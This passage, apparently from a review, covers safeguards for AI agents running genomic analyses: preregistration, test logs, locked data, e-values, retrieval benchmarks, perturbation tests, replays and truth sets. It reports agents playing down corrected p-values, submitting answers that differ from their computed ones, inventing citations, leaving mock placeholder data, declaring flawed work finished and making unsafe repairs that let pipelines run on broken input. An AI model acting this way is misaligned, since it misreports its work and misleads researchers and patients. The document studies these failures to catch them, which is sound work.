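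Specifying the question and the outcome is not enough, because Bertran and colleagues' agents reached widely different estimates even though both were fixed. A fuller plan helps. When the researchers gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, most of the new estimates fell close to that team's result, even though the agents could depart from the method when they saw a reason to.

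Such reruns can also test a plan before anyone uses it. A laboratory could give several agents the plan, along with practice data or a copy of the real data with the patient labels shuffled. If the agents produce different analyses, the plan has a gap, and the differences in their code will show where.

A standard set before the agent starts will still have some gaps. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices under a fixed list of headings, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit, and in one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

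The plan should include the exact prompt, because asking for "the most compelling result" tells the agent to select among its results. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

### A registered sequence of tool calls

Preregistration means depositing the plan with a public registry before seeing the data, so that nobody can quietly change it afterwards. Researchers usually write such plans in prose, which is laborious and makes the plan hard to compare with what they later did. Corpas and colleagues suggest registering the analysis as a sequence of tool calls with fixed settings. Once the data arrive, the agent runs the sequence exactly, and software compares the registered steps with the executed ones, showing every departure as a difference between two files.

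They haven't tested the idea, and it works best if the agent uses a library of versioned tools. An agent that writes its own code would first have to write the script on practice data, and the laboratory would register that script. The comparison will also pick up harmless repairs, so someone has to distinguish a rebuilt index file from a changed filter. The plan can make this easier by listing the repairs an agent may make alone and the changes it must ask about first.

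A harder problem is that much genomic data is already public, so a researcher can run twelve analyses in private, register the one that worked and then repeat it as if for the first time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a defence for studies in which a language model produces part of the data, for instance by judging from food diaries whether people ate less. The researchers register the analysis and then run it with the first suitable model released after that date, which they can't have tried beforehand. This protects against tinkering with the model, but it does much less for a comparison of gene expression, where an older model would probably have shown the researcher much the same pattern in the same public data.

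### A log of every test, and a correction for them

If the agent explores, the laboratory needs to know how many tests it ran, and the agent's own account is a poor source. In the trials without real effects, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, for a median of 312 to 378 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the result. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected value in their opening lines, so a reader who stopped there would usually have seen a false discovery with a low p-value.

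The software that runs the agent's code should therefore keep the log. For every test, including those the agent abandoned, it should record the outcome, samples, filters, model and p-value. This log is one part of a provenance record.

With a complete list, the laboratory can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit: its rank, divided by the number of tests, times the chosen false discovery rate. It then finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit and reports everything up to that rank. Take ten tests at a rate of 5%, of which five have p-values above 0.05 and the others are as follows:

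| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first four count as hits, including the second, which misses its own limit. Without correction, there would be five hits. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, would leave one.

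Suppose an agent runs twelve versions of an analysis of 20,000 genes, which makes 240,000 tests. If all the versions pick out the same 100 genes with the same p-values, pooling them doesn't change the p-value threshold, because the hits and the tests both grow twelvefold. If only one version finds them, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be below about 0.00002 instead of 0.00025. The laboratory then has to report the whole pooled list, because the guarantee doesn't cover a part of it that someone chooses afterwards.

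The correction also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way, and that each is valid. If the agent has counted cells as if they were donors, the p-values are invalid and the correction won't fix them.

The choice of tests on the list also matters. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a correction is only sure to work if the list is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported, even those it would have tried only if the data had looked different. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol the data from a famous study of minimum wages. It counted 26 analyses, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, the count ranged from 6 to 194. Across all these runs, the agent settled on 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. The agent's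 list was therefore too short to guarantee that the correction would work, even though correcting for it was enough to make the result non-significant.

A log can also show how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues define the m-value as the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of the results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. If a reported result has a low m-value, someone may have picked it from the edge of the range. However, the m-value depends on which agents and prompts produced the other analyses, and a typical result can still be wrong if all the agents make the same mistake.

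### A locked portion of the data

No one needs to count the agent's tests if the final test uses data the agent has never seen. Before the run, someone puts some of the samples where the agent can't access them. The agent explores the rest freely and delivers one finished script. The laboratory runs that script once on the locked samples and reports the result, whatever it is.

The split between exploratory and locked data has to follow the study's independent units. In single-cell data, all of a donor's cells go on the same side, because cells from one donor resemble each other and dividing them would let exploratory findings reappear in the locked data. Quality checks and batch corrections must not use the locked samples either.

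The script runs on the locked data only once because each run reveals something about them. If the agent sees a weak result, changes a filter and tries again, the locked data gradually become part of the exploration. After twelve tries, the chance of a false hit can again be as high as 46%. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that repeated use of the same data can mislead an analyst even when no single step looks wrong.

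Splitting the data also reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A test with 80% power on the full data has about 51% on half of it. Many genomic studies have too few donors to split, and a single family can't be split at all.

If the data are public, the agent may also already know the answer. In the minimum-wage analysis, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original paper by name in 18.7% of its runs. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. A locked file offers little protection if its results were in the model's training data. Even if the agent hasn't seen the results, samples from one study share the same laboratory and biases, so the final test guards against chance findings but can't replace replication in other cohorts.

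### Adding up evidence with e-values

The methods so far suit a single decisive test, but agents often gather evidence piece by piece and stop when they have enough. Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because an agent that keeps testing until one falls below 0.05 will eventually get one, even when there is no real effect. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* (Branda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents working in many steps need a false-positive budget that covers the whole sequence.

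E-values provide a standard of proof. An e-value is a non-negative number that a test computes from the data, and its average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against "no effect". If there is no effect, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence of an effect.

The agent can reinvest its winnings by multiplying the e-values. If each bet is fair given everything that came before, the running product also averages at most 1. The product therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, because a higher chance would pull the average above 1. This limit holds even if the agent watches the product and stops as soon as it reaches 20. The threshold is 20 for a 5% error rate and 10 for a 10% error rate.

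Suppose four tests give e-values of 3, 0.8, 5 and 2. The running product is 3, then 2.4, then 12, then 24. It passes the threshold of 20 at the fourth test, so the agent can stop and report an effect. The second test counted against the hypothesis and lowered the product. An agent that left it out would get 30 and lose the guarantee.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built on this idea. One agent breaks a broad hypothesis, such as "this gene regulates that protein", into narrower claims that data can test. This agent receives only the names and descriptions of the data tables. A language model checks that each proposed test is relevant to the hypothesis, and a second agent runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where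 κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2. The first test finds nothing (p = 1) and gives an e-value of 0.5, which implies a κ of 0.5. The second, on gene expression across tissues, gives p = 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, bringing the total to 2.67. The third test fails to run. The fourth, on rare variants, gives p = 0.00047 and brings the total to 30.78. We would get the same total if the failed test also counted as p = 1 and halved the evidence, which is a sensible penalty for a test that produced no result.

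This conversion formula is conservative. It turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20.

To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns in real datasets so that any link had to be due to chance. They aimed for an error rate of 10%, with a threshold of 10. The table gives the share of false hypotheses that each version accepted on a set of mixed scientific questions and on two sets about genes and immune proteins:

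| Version | Mixed questions | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | Not reported |

The full system's error rate stayed close to its target, and the system accepted 58 to 64% of the true hypotheses. The 10.3% error rate is slightly above the target, but within the variation between runs. With a weaker model, the error rate was 78% even though the mathematics was the same, because the guarantee depends on what the agents do.

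It assumes that the p-values are valid, that the agent chooses each test before seeing the data for that test, and that the agent bases its decision to stop only on what it has already seen. It also assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every narrower claim is false too.

The last assumption is the weakest in biology. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway genes are both active in T cells, so their expression will rise and fall with the number of T cells in a tissue, whether or not one regulates the other. The second test in the example could therefore succeed even if the hypothesis were false. The relevance check is supposed to catch such tests, but it passed 85% of proposals as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

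Huang and colleagues also assume that the model's training is independent of the data. This is doubtful for public databases, whose main results appear in many papers. The error rates don't measure how much this matters, because they come from freshly shuffled columns, whose results no model could have learned. Finally, the guarantee covers one hypothesis at a time. A laboratory that runs POPPER on 1,000 false hypotheses at the 10% level should expect up to 100 of them to pass.

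### The case for letting the agent explore

One objection to fixing the plan in advance is that it removes what makes an agent useful. The agent becomes a pipeline that can't follow up a surprising cluster of cells or drop a model that plainly doesn't fit, and if the plan names the wrong outcome, the analysis will miss a real effect elsewhere. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer a way to let the agent explore first and correct the result afterwards.

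An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. The method therefore reruns the agent hundreds of times on random subsamples of the data and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If the agent chooses that analysis more often on subsamples where the result looks favourable, the method multiplies the p-value by the ratio of the selection rate on those subsamples to the overall rate. In an analysis of immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often on favourable subsamples as it did overall, so the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030.

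In the trials without real effects, this cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It required 640 extra runs per result, or around $1,000 at the cost per run that Miao and colleagues reported. The method also needs many independent samples, because each subsample in these trials contained only a tenth of the participants. A study with 12 donors is too small for it. The method corrects only for the agent's choices, not for the selection a researcher introduces by rewriting the prompt after reading the results.

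The same team also measured how much exploration reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. They gave the programme a real effect on employment and compared a test fixed in advance with the agent's corrected finding. The fixed test detected the smaller of two effects 79% of the time, and the corrected finding was significant 49% of the time. For the larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. Splitting the data in half would have given about 51% and 86% at best, which is roughly as good as the correction and doesn't need the extra runs.

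This comparison favours the plan because the fixed test used an outcome that the researchers knew the programme affected. A plan that named one of the unaffected outcomes would have found an effect only by chance. So a plan is the better choice when the laboratory has a definite question, and exploration is worth its drawbacks when the laboratory doesn't yet know what to look for.

The intended use of a result can determine how much freedom the agent gets. If the result will only suggest the next experiment, the agent can explore freely, provided that the log is complete and everyone calls the output a lead. A publishable claim needs a plan or a final test on data the agent hasn't seen, and exploration can come before either. For a diagnosis, exploration should end before the first patient's sample arrives, and the agent should run fixed steps and stop if one fails.

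## Checking the data, the code and the run

Technical checks establish whether the agent ran the analysis correctly on the right data. They mainly guard against silent failures, which are errors that produce a plausible but wrong result without stopping the run. The checks are best done in the order of the analysis, because a mistake in the first file spoils every step after it.

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
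|---|---|---|
| Did the agent retrieve the right data? | Missing or surplus records | The number of records differs from the database's own count, or a country or period is absent |
| Are the input files sound? | Empty, damaged or mislabelled files | A full report from a file with nothing in it, or labels that contradict the plan |
| Do the data suit the tools? | A different reference genome, sequencing platform or ancestry | DNA letters that don't match the reference, or unexpected variant frequencies |
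| Does the report match the output? | Invented or substituted results | Genes or numbers that no output file contains |
| Can someone repeat the run? | Unrecorded steps, versions or manual changes | A replay that stops or produces different files |

### Retrieving the right data

Many analyses start with a search of a public database. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) tested this step with VirBench, a set of 120 queries about 40 pathogens for NCBI Virus, a US government portal to virus sequences. Each query combines up to nine conditions, such as host, country, collection date and minimum sequence length. The researchers ran every query by hand in the portal's web interface and recorded how many sequences matched. Six agents then tried each query three times, and a run counted as correct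 only if it returned exactly that number.

The task is harder for a program than for a person, because some of the web interface's filters aren't available to programs. An agent has to combine several services, fetch results in batches of up to 1,000 records and do the remaining filtering itself. Agents returned too few sequences when they stopped partway, and often returned too many when they misapplied a filter. The researchers wrote a tool, gget virus, that does all of this in one command, and repeated the test with agents told to use it.

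| Agent | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (using Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

With the tool, Sonnet 4 did about as well as GPT-5.5 without it. GPT-5.5's wrong runs fell from about 31 in 360 to one with the tool. Asking GPT-5.5 again would rarely have exposed the errors, because even without the tool it gave almost exactly the same count every time.

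The test somewhat favours gget virus, because the same team made both and designed the tool to imitate the web interface that supplied the answers. One query asks for influenza sequences from Korea. Three match, but their location field is empty and "Korea" appears only in the virus's name. The web interface and gget virus also search the name, but an agent that filtered on the location field would fail. The scoring is otherwise lenient. An agent passes if it returns the right number of sequences, even if they are the wrong ones, or if its search fails on a query whose correct answer is zero. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were tested, supplied the tokens for the test, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute.

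*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, Anthropic, 2026) shows how a bad retrieval can distort the rest of an analysis. The task was to retrieve Ebola sequences from people in Africa in the first half of 2014, and 266 sequences matched. Sonnet 4, the weakest agent in the test, returned 106, 15 and 5 in three runs with the same prompt. Luebbert's team used each set to estimate when the outbreak's viruses last shared an ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The sequences retrieved by hand gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the two smaller sets gave 1922, which anyone would question. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks reasonable but is wrong because the agent missed the sequences from Guinea.

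The team also used Ebola sequences to look for mutations at the sites where two antibody treatments bind. The agent's first attempt came close to the manual result. The second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third picked out different positions. Someone who saw only one of these results would have had no reason to doubt it.

A reviewer can catch most such errors in a few minutes by repeating the query in the web interface and comparing the counts. Breaking the counts down by country and month also helps, and would have shown that Guinea was missing. A count of exactly 1,000 is suspicious because the agent may have fetched only the first batch.

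These checks are still worth making when the agent has a good tool. Most of the remaining errors in VirBench came from agents that retrieved the right records and then filtered them again incorrectly. Other agents read only part of a large file or set the wrong options. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool despite being instructed to.

### Noticing bad input

Even the right file may arrive empty, cut short or mislabelled. ClawBio, the skill library that Corpas maintains, includes a skill that reads a person's genetic variants and reports their likely response to various drugs. According to Corpas and colleagues, a computational biologist gave this skill an empty file soon after the library's release, and it returned an "all-normal" report with recommended doses for 51 drugs. The software may have assumed that a gene was normal whenever the file listed no variant for it. Such a report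 could lead to a harmful dose for a patient who carries a risky variant.

ClawBio's contributors fixed the fault, and Corpas and colleagues retested the skill on June 2, 2026. They gave it an empty file, a file without genetic data and a file that contained only comments. The skill stopped with an error message each time. They also gave it a valid file, and it produced a complete report. The valid file served as a control, because software that rejected every file would also have passed the first three tests.

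The retest was a small perturbation test, which deliberately gives a system damaged, empty or misleading input to see whether it detects the problem. All three bad files were easy cases because they were completely unusable. A file missing half of the relevant positions would be a harder and more realistic test. The retest also covered only the skill, not an agent using it. An agent that receives the error message might still write its own code to work around the error.

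*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) ran perturbation tests on whole analyses. Its ten tasks include finding the mutation behind a simulated case of cystic fibrosis in a family, comparing gene activity between two groups of yeast samples, and identifying viruses in a dolphin's faeces. With clean data, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, three other leading models completed more than 90%, and the best model with downloadable weights completed 82.5%. These figures measure completion rather than accuracy, because the language model that graded the runs was told to prioritise finishing the pipeline over getting the right result.

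The researchers then damaged some of the input files. The agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks. In three of those seven, it flagged the problem and went on with another analysis or a freshly downloaded reference file. In a fourth, it carried on until a later program failed. Counting the three tasks in which it noticed nothing, the agent kept going in at least seven of the ten. Downloading a fresh copy of a damaged reference file may be sensible, but damaged patient data can't be replaced that way.

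The cystic fibrosis task shows that a readable file can cause a silent failure. The researchers scrambled the sample sheet so that it contradicted the prompt. The agent used it anyway and reported the wrong result. Comparing the sample sheet with the plan would have caught the error.

In another version of the test, the researchers added decoy files that the agent should have ignored, but the agent used them in two tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included an extra organism. In the other, it searched for bacteria in a database of viruses. Both errors would be visible in a list of the files the code opened.

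Finally, the researchers padded the prompts with 800 to 1,900 words of relevant-sounding but unnecessary background. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. It fell by 100 points in three tasks, did not change in three others and rose by 75 points in one. With only one attempt per task, some of these changes may be due to chance. The same is true of the tests with damaged files and decoys, and newer models may do better. Still, keeping background reading out of the prompt carries little risk for a laboratory.

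How an agent responds to a fault matters more than whether it mentions it. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of 23 models, scores this response separately from planning and interpretation. The agent can't repair some of the test's faults, such as an empty or truncated file, so it should stop. Cribbs reports the results in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* for Entelo Bio, which made the test. Opus 4.7 correctly refused to continue in 75% of cases and never made an unsafe repair, meaning one that lets the pipeline finish on broken data. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of cases. These percentages are consistent with as few as 12 attempts per model, so small differences between models mean little. But a 50% rate of unsafe repairs is far too high for a laboratory that relies on the agent to report faults.

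Cribbs recommends checking files independently of the language model, so that the agent can't declare its own broken work finished. Ordinary software can confirm that a file isn't empty, is complete, has the expected columns and lists the samples named in the plan. If any check fails, the software should block the next step.

The same software should count the reads, samples and variants that enter and leave each step, because data can also be lost during the run. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may discard low-quality reads without reporting how much coverage it has lost. In the family exome, the counts would show if many of the mother's reads were missing.

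A laboratory can run its own perturbation test before it adopts an agent. It should make several damaged copies of a dataset it knows well: one empty, one cut short, one with swapped sample labels and one with a file that doesn't belong. The swapped labels are the most informative case because no program will crash on them. The agent passes if it names the problem in each damaged copy without producing a final result, and completes the analysis on an undamaged copy.

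### Data outside a tool's tested range

A valid file can still contain the wrong kind of data for a tool. Developers test each tool on a certain range of data, but most tools will run on data outside that range without reporting a problem. Corpas and colleagues argue that current agents will complete such analyses without flagging the mismatch. They base this on the known limits of the tools and did not measure how often it happens.

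An agent may, for example, mix reference genomes by chaining together tools that default to different versions, such as GRCh37 and GRCh38. The resulting file has the correct format but the wrong positions. Ang and colleagues add that the error can pass from alignment to annotation, figures and the draft paper without independent review. The error is easy to test for because a variant file lists the reference letter at each position, and software can compare these letters with the genome named in the report. Two unrelated positions share a letter only about a quarter of the time, so a file with the wrong numbering won't match at most positions.

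A change of sequencing platform can cause similar trouble. Some machines read at most a few hundred letters at a time and others read many thousands, and the two types make different errors. A variant caller tuned to the errors of short reads may report those of long reads as real variants. The reviewer can tell from the read lengths which type of machine was used, then look up whether the caller's developers tested it on that type. A change of tissue can also cause errors, because a program trained to label cells from healthy tissue may assign diseased cells to healthy categories.

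Ancestry is harder to check because nothing in the file format reveals a mismatch. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Most of these scores come from data on people of European ancestry. Corpas and colleagues expect an agent to pick one of those unless told otherwise, because they are the easiest to find.

The score can then mislead even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the variants in a score are more common in another population for reasons unrelated to the disease, which raises that population's average score one standard deviation above the European average. An average person from that population would rank at the 84th percentile on the European scale and might receive a warning about a raised risk they don't have.

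Ancestry also affects the search for rare variants. Suppose 2% of the gene copies in one population carry a harmless variant that no one else has, and that this population supplies 3% of a database. The variant's overall frequency in the database is 0.06%, so it would pass a filter that removes everything above 0.1% and look like a rare candidate for causing disease. If the patient comes from that population, filtering on the variant's 2% frequency there would remove it.

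Corpas and colleagues want every tool to state the populations on which its developers tested it, and agents to flag or refuse uses outside them. They also suggest automatic warnings when the data show signs of a mismatch, such as unexpected variant frequencies or a sample that lies far from the reference group on a plot of genetic similarity. Until agents do this reliably, the reviewer should ask for a short table listing the genome version, platform, tissue and ancestry on which each tool was tested, next to those of the study. If a cell is blank, it is not known whether the tool works on the study's data.

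### Matching the report to the output

An agent's written report can disagree with its own analysis. Some agents in EpiBench computed the right answer and then submitted a different one. Corpas and colleagues describe how an agent working in genomics may also invent information, by citing a link between a gene and a disease that no study has found, making up a reference, or combining facts about two unrelated parts of the genome into one annotation.

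An agent's claim to have finished the work is not good evidence that it has. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected eight accounts of projects in which agents wrote or rewrote scientific software. They concluded that the agents' assessments of their own work were unreliable. In seven of the projects, people decided whether the work was correct. OpenAI's summary under the same title (2026) adds that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. OpenAI sells one of the agents and led the report, so it had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

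The reviewer should therefore trace each gene, number and p-value in the report's conclusions to an output file that contains it and to the script that produced that file. For each claim about what a gene does, the reviewer should confirm that a database entry or paper exists and supports it. If the report has too many claims to trace, the reviewer can check those the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest.

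Placeholder data are a particular risk when an agent can't get a program or a download to work. The agent may create a small table of made-up values so that the next step will run, and then leave it in place. *BioAgent Bench* instructs its grader not to count mock results as completed steps and to check for the files that earlier steps should have produced. But the grader sees only the names of intermediate files, so a file with the right name and made-up contents could still pass.

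Placeholders are usually visible in the code. A reviewer can search it for words such as "mock", "dummy", "example" and "simulated", random-number functions that the method doesn't need, and results typed in as text. Instructions that switch to default values when a step fails also need close checking. Warning signs in the output include sample names that don't appear in the input, the same value repeated across many genes, and a large step that finished in a second.

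A script can also prevent some mismatches by inserting the numbers into the report directly from the output files, so that the language model doesn't have to reproduce them. The model can still describe the numbers wrongly, so someone has to read the sentences around them.

### Repeating the run

A second person should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same result. This requires a provenance record, which lists the data, software versions, settings and decisions behind the result. A Neurogenomics tutorial on ClawBio shows a simple version, in which the software saves its report along with the exact command, a list of the installed software, and a checksum for every input and output file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. It changes if even one letter in the file changes, so anyone can use it to check whether the file is still the same.

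The clinical tier that Corpas and colleagues propose requires locked software versions, signed records and an audit trail in the form of BioCompute Objects, a standard format for describing how someone processed sequencing data. They also want every agent to have a replay mode. The log would list each of the language model's decisions, such as the choice of a caller or a threshold. The replay would carry out these decisions without running the model again, since its output might differ the second time.

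A replay also needs the original data. According to ClawBio's documentation, some replays work only if the original external inputs are still available. Public databases change, so the same query may return more records next month. Nearly all the VirBench queries include a latest release date for this reason, but a date limit can't undo later corrections to old records. Saving the record identifiers and a copy of the files is safer. The gget virus tool writes a summary of each query, with its settings, the software version, the effect of the filters and any failed requests.

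If the replay produces the same files, the recorded steps and data are enough to produce the result, so nobody edited a table by hand or left out a step that mattered. The files can differ for harmless reasons, such as a program writing the date into its output. In that case, the reviewer should compare the genes and numbers instead of the checksums.

A perfect replay does not show that the decisions were right. Replaying the faulty ClawBio analysis on the same empty file would have produced the same "all-normal" report. A replay will also repeat a wrong genome version, a confounded comparison or a made-up table in the script.

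A replay also doesn't show what the agent would do if it started afresh. Fa and colleagues compared four runs of their simplest task, counting the reads from each gene transcript. The agent used the same program every time, but with three different combinations of options. The final counts still agreed almost perfectly. On other tasks, results varied a good deal between runs. A fresh run can therefore reveal choices that affect the answer, which a replay can't do because it holds them fixed.

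Like the log of tests, the record should include failed attempts. Ang and colleagues propose a reporting format, THREAD-Bio, that links the original question to the data, the agent's actions, the results, the evidence for and against, the human approvals and the final claim. It doesn't require the model's private reasoning. None of the published systems they reviewed consistently described this complete link. The format is a proposal rather than an accepted standard, but a reviewer can still use it as a test by picking one sentence from the conclusions and trying to trace it back to the samples.

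### Tested tools or the agent's own code

The amount of checking needed depends heavily on whether the agent uses existing tools or writes its own. CellAtria, AstraZeneca's agent for single-cell data, runs a standard pipeline. AutoBA writes code for each analysis and repairs it when it fails. This lets it do analyses that no existing tool covers, but a repair that gets the code to run may leave a scientific error in place.

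*VirBench* is the best evidence for restricting the agent, since it compares the same agents with and without a dedicated tool, but it covers only retrieval, where each query has one exact answer. *FlowBench* found a similar gap in planning. Cribbs reports that most models produced a valid plan all or nearly all of the time when the prompt named the tools, but only 44 to 57% of the time when they had to choose the tools themselves. Cheap and expensive models did about equally well. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which accepts only plans that match a list made in advance. Every model failed on the same block of prompts, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the list omits a valid choice. Naming the tools in the prompt is an easy precaution either way.

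Restricting an agent to existing tools has its own risks. The ClawBio skill was an existing tool, and anyone who gave it an empty file would have received the same false report. An error in a shared tool can affect all its users, though one fix corrects it for everyone who updates. A restricted agent can also pick the wrong tool, or force an unusual experiment into a standard pipeline because no better tool is available to it. Luebbert expects the accuracy advantage of dedicated tools to shrink, perhaps soon, as models learn to handle awkward databases on their own. But code that an agent writes anew each time would still be slower and harder to audit.

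When the agent does write its own code, the most convincing check is to compare its output with something outside the agent. In the projects collected by Li and colleagues, agents did best when people could compare the output with an established program's output or with limits set beforehand. One group used agents to rewrite STAR, a widely used program for aligning RNA reads. On 10,000 yeast reads, the new version agreed with the old one 99.8% of the time. This is a good result for a first test, but the same rate of disagreement would affect about 185,000 reads in a dataset of 100 million. The human genome is also much larger and more repetitive than the yeast genome. The contributors also found that real data repeatedly exposed errors that small synthetic datasets had missed.

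A laboratory can combine the two approaches. The agent can use fixed, tested tools for retrieval, alignment, variant calling and statistics, where an error would be hard to see in the result, and write its own code to connect these steps and draw the figures. If it needs new code for a step that could change the conclusion, someone who understands the method should read that code and compare its output on real data with that of an established program before anyone uses the result.

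## Testing a result against known answers and independent data

A run can pass every technical check and still produce a wrong result, so someone has to compare the result with outside evidence. To test the method, the laboratory runs the agent on data whose correct result is already known and counts the mistakes. To test a finding, it checks whether the finding holds in independent data. For example, if a gene is more active in patients with a disease, it should also be more active in patients whose data the agent has never analysed. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other, because an accurate method can still pick out a chance difference among 12 donors, and a method that misses most real effects can still find a real one.

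### Truth sets

For DNA variants, the standard truth sets come from the Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosts. Its most widely used sample, HG002, comes from a man whose parents' samples are also in the collection. Anyone can obtain the cells and sequence them. The consortium works out the true variants by combining many analyses. According to *Dysgu*, a paper on a variant caller, one HG002 truth set draws on five sequencing technologies, 68 sets of calls and manual review.

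To test an agent, a laboratory gives it HG002 reads and compares its variants with the truth set, usually with the program hap.py. Recall is the share of true variants that the agent found, and precision is the share of its calls that are true. Suppose the truth set contains 4 million variants, and the agent finds 3.96 million of them but also reports 20,000 that aren't in it. Its recall is 3.96 million out of 4 million, or 99.0%, and its precision is 3.96 million out of 3.98 million, or 99.5%. *Systematic comparison of germline variant calling pipelines cross multiple next-generation sequencers* counts a call as a match only if it has the right genotype as well as the right position. The genotype is whether one or both copies of the DNA carry the variant.

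The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, about 0.992 here. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) report in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* that the best pipelines now approach 0.999. That corresponds to about 8,000 errors instead of the 60,000 in the example.

Even 99.5% precision can be too low for finding rare events. If the 20,000 false calls were spread evenly over the genome, about 310 would fall in the exome, where a child has roughly one to three new mutations. A laboratory looking for *de novo* variants should therefore score the list of *de novo* candidates, not only the full set of calls. It can do this by running the whole family search on HG002 and his parents.

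The score also covers only part of the genome, because the comparison normally includes only regions where the consortium is confident of the answer. Version 4.2.1 of the HG002 truth set left out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the other chromosomes. Newer versions still exclude 122 medically relevant genes that are hard to read. If the agent's candidate is in one of those genes, a high F1 score is not evidence that the call is right.

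Hansen and colleagues have filled most of these gaps with a nearly complete HG002 genome, which has no detectable errors over 99.4% of its length. They used it to score an earlier reconstruction of the same genome and found 66,544 errors. More than half were outside the high-confidence regions of the variant truth set, so the usual test would have missed them.

The new genome also exposed mistakes in the old truth set. In the regions that both covered reliably, they differed at 219 variants, and nearly all of these were errors in version 4.2.1. That is few compared with 8,000, but it means that some of a good pipeline's apparent mistakes are correct calls. The consortium therefore asks people to inspect the reads. In *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, collaborators examined small samples of false positives and false negatives and judged whether the truth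 set or the tested pipeline was right. A laboratory can do the same with ten or twenty of the variants where its agent's calls differ from the truth set.

### Planted signals and controls

Most analyses that agents run have no truth set. For example, nobody knows every gene whose activity differs between diseased and healthy tissue. The laboratory can plant a known answer instead. It can add synthetic RNA in known amounts to the samples before sequencing, or use software to raise the counts of 100 randomly chosen genes in half of the samples and see how many of them the agent finds. The planted differences should be as small as the ones the study is meant to detect, since finding a tenfold change is little evidence that the agent can find a 30% change.

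A positive control is a real effect that the analysis should find. For example, if the samples come from men and women, genes on the Y chromosome should be active only in the men. An agent that doesn't find this may have swapped the sample labels. A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference, such as one between two random groups of healthy donors. CRISPR screens have their own controls built into the experiment.

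### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels turns any dataset into a negative control. The laboratory randomly reassigns the labels "patient" and "healthy" and repeats the analysis. Any link between the labels and the genes is now due to chance, so a sound analysis should find nothing.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives a worked example using recordings of brain activity. One model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with a score of 0.836, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses and refitted the classifier 100 times, the average score fell to 0.503, and no shuffle matched the real score. Another model scored 0.670 at distinguishing Alzheimer's from a different dementia, but the shuffled scores varied so much that about nine of the 100 were at least as high (p = 0.099).

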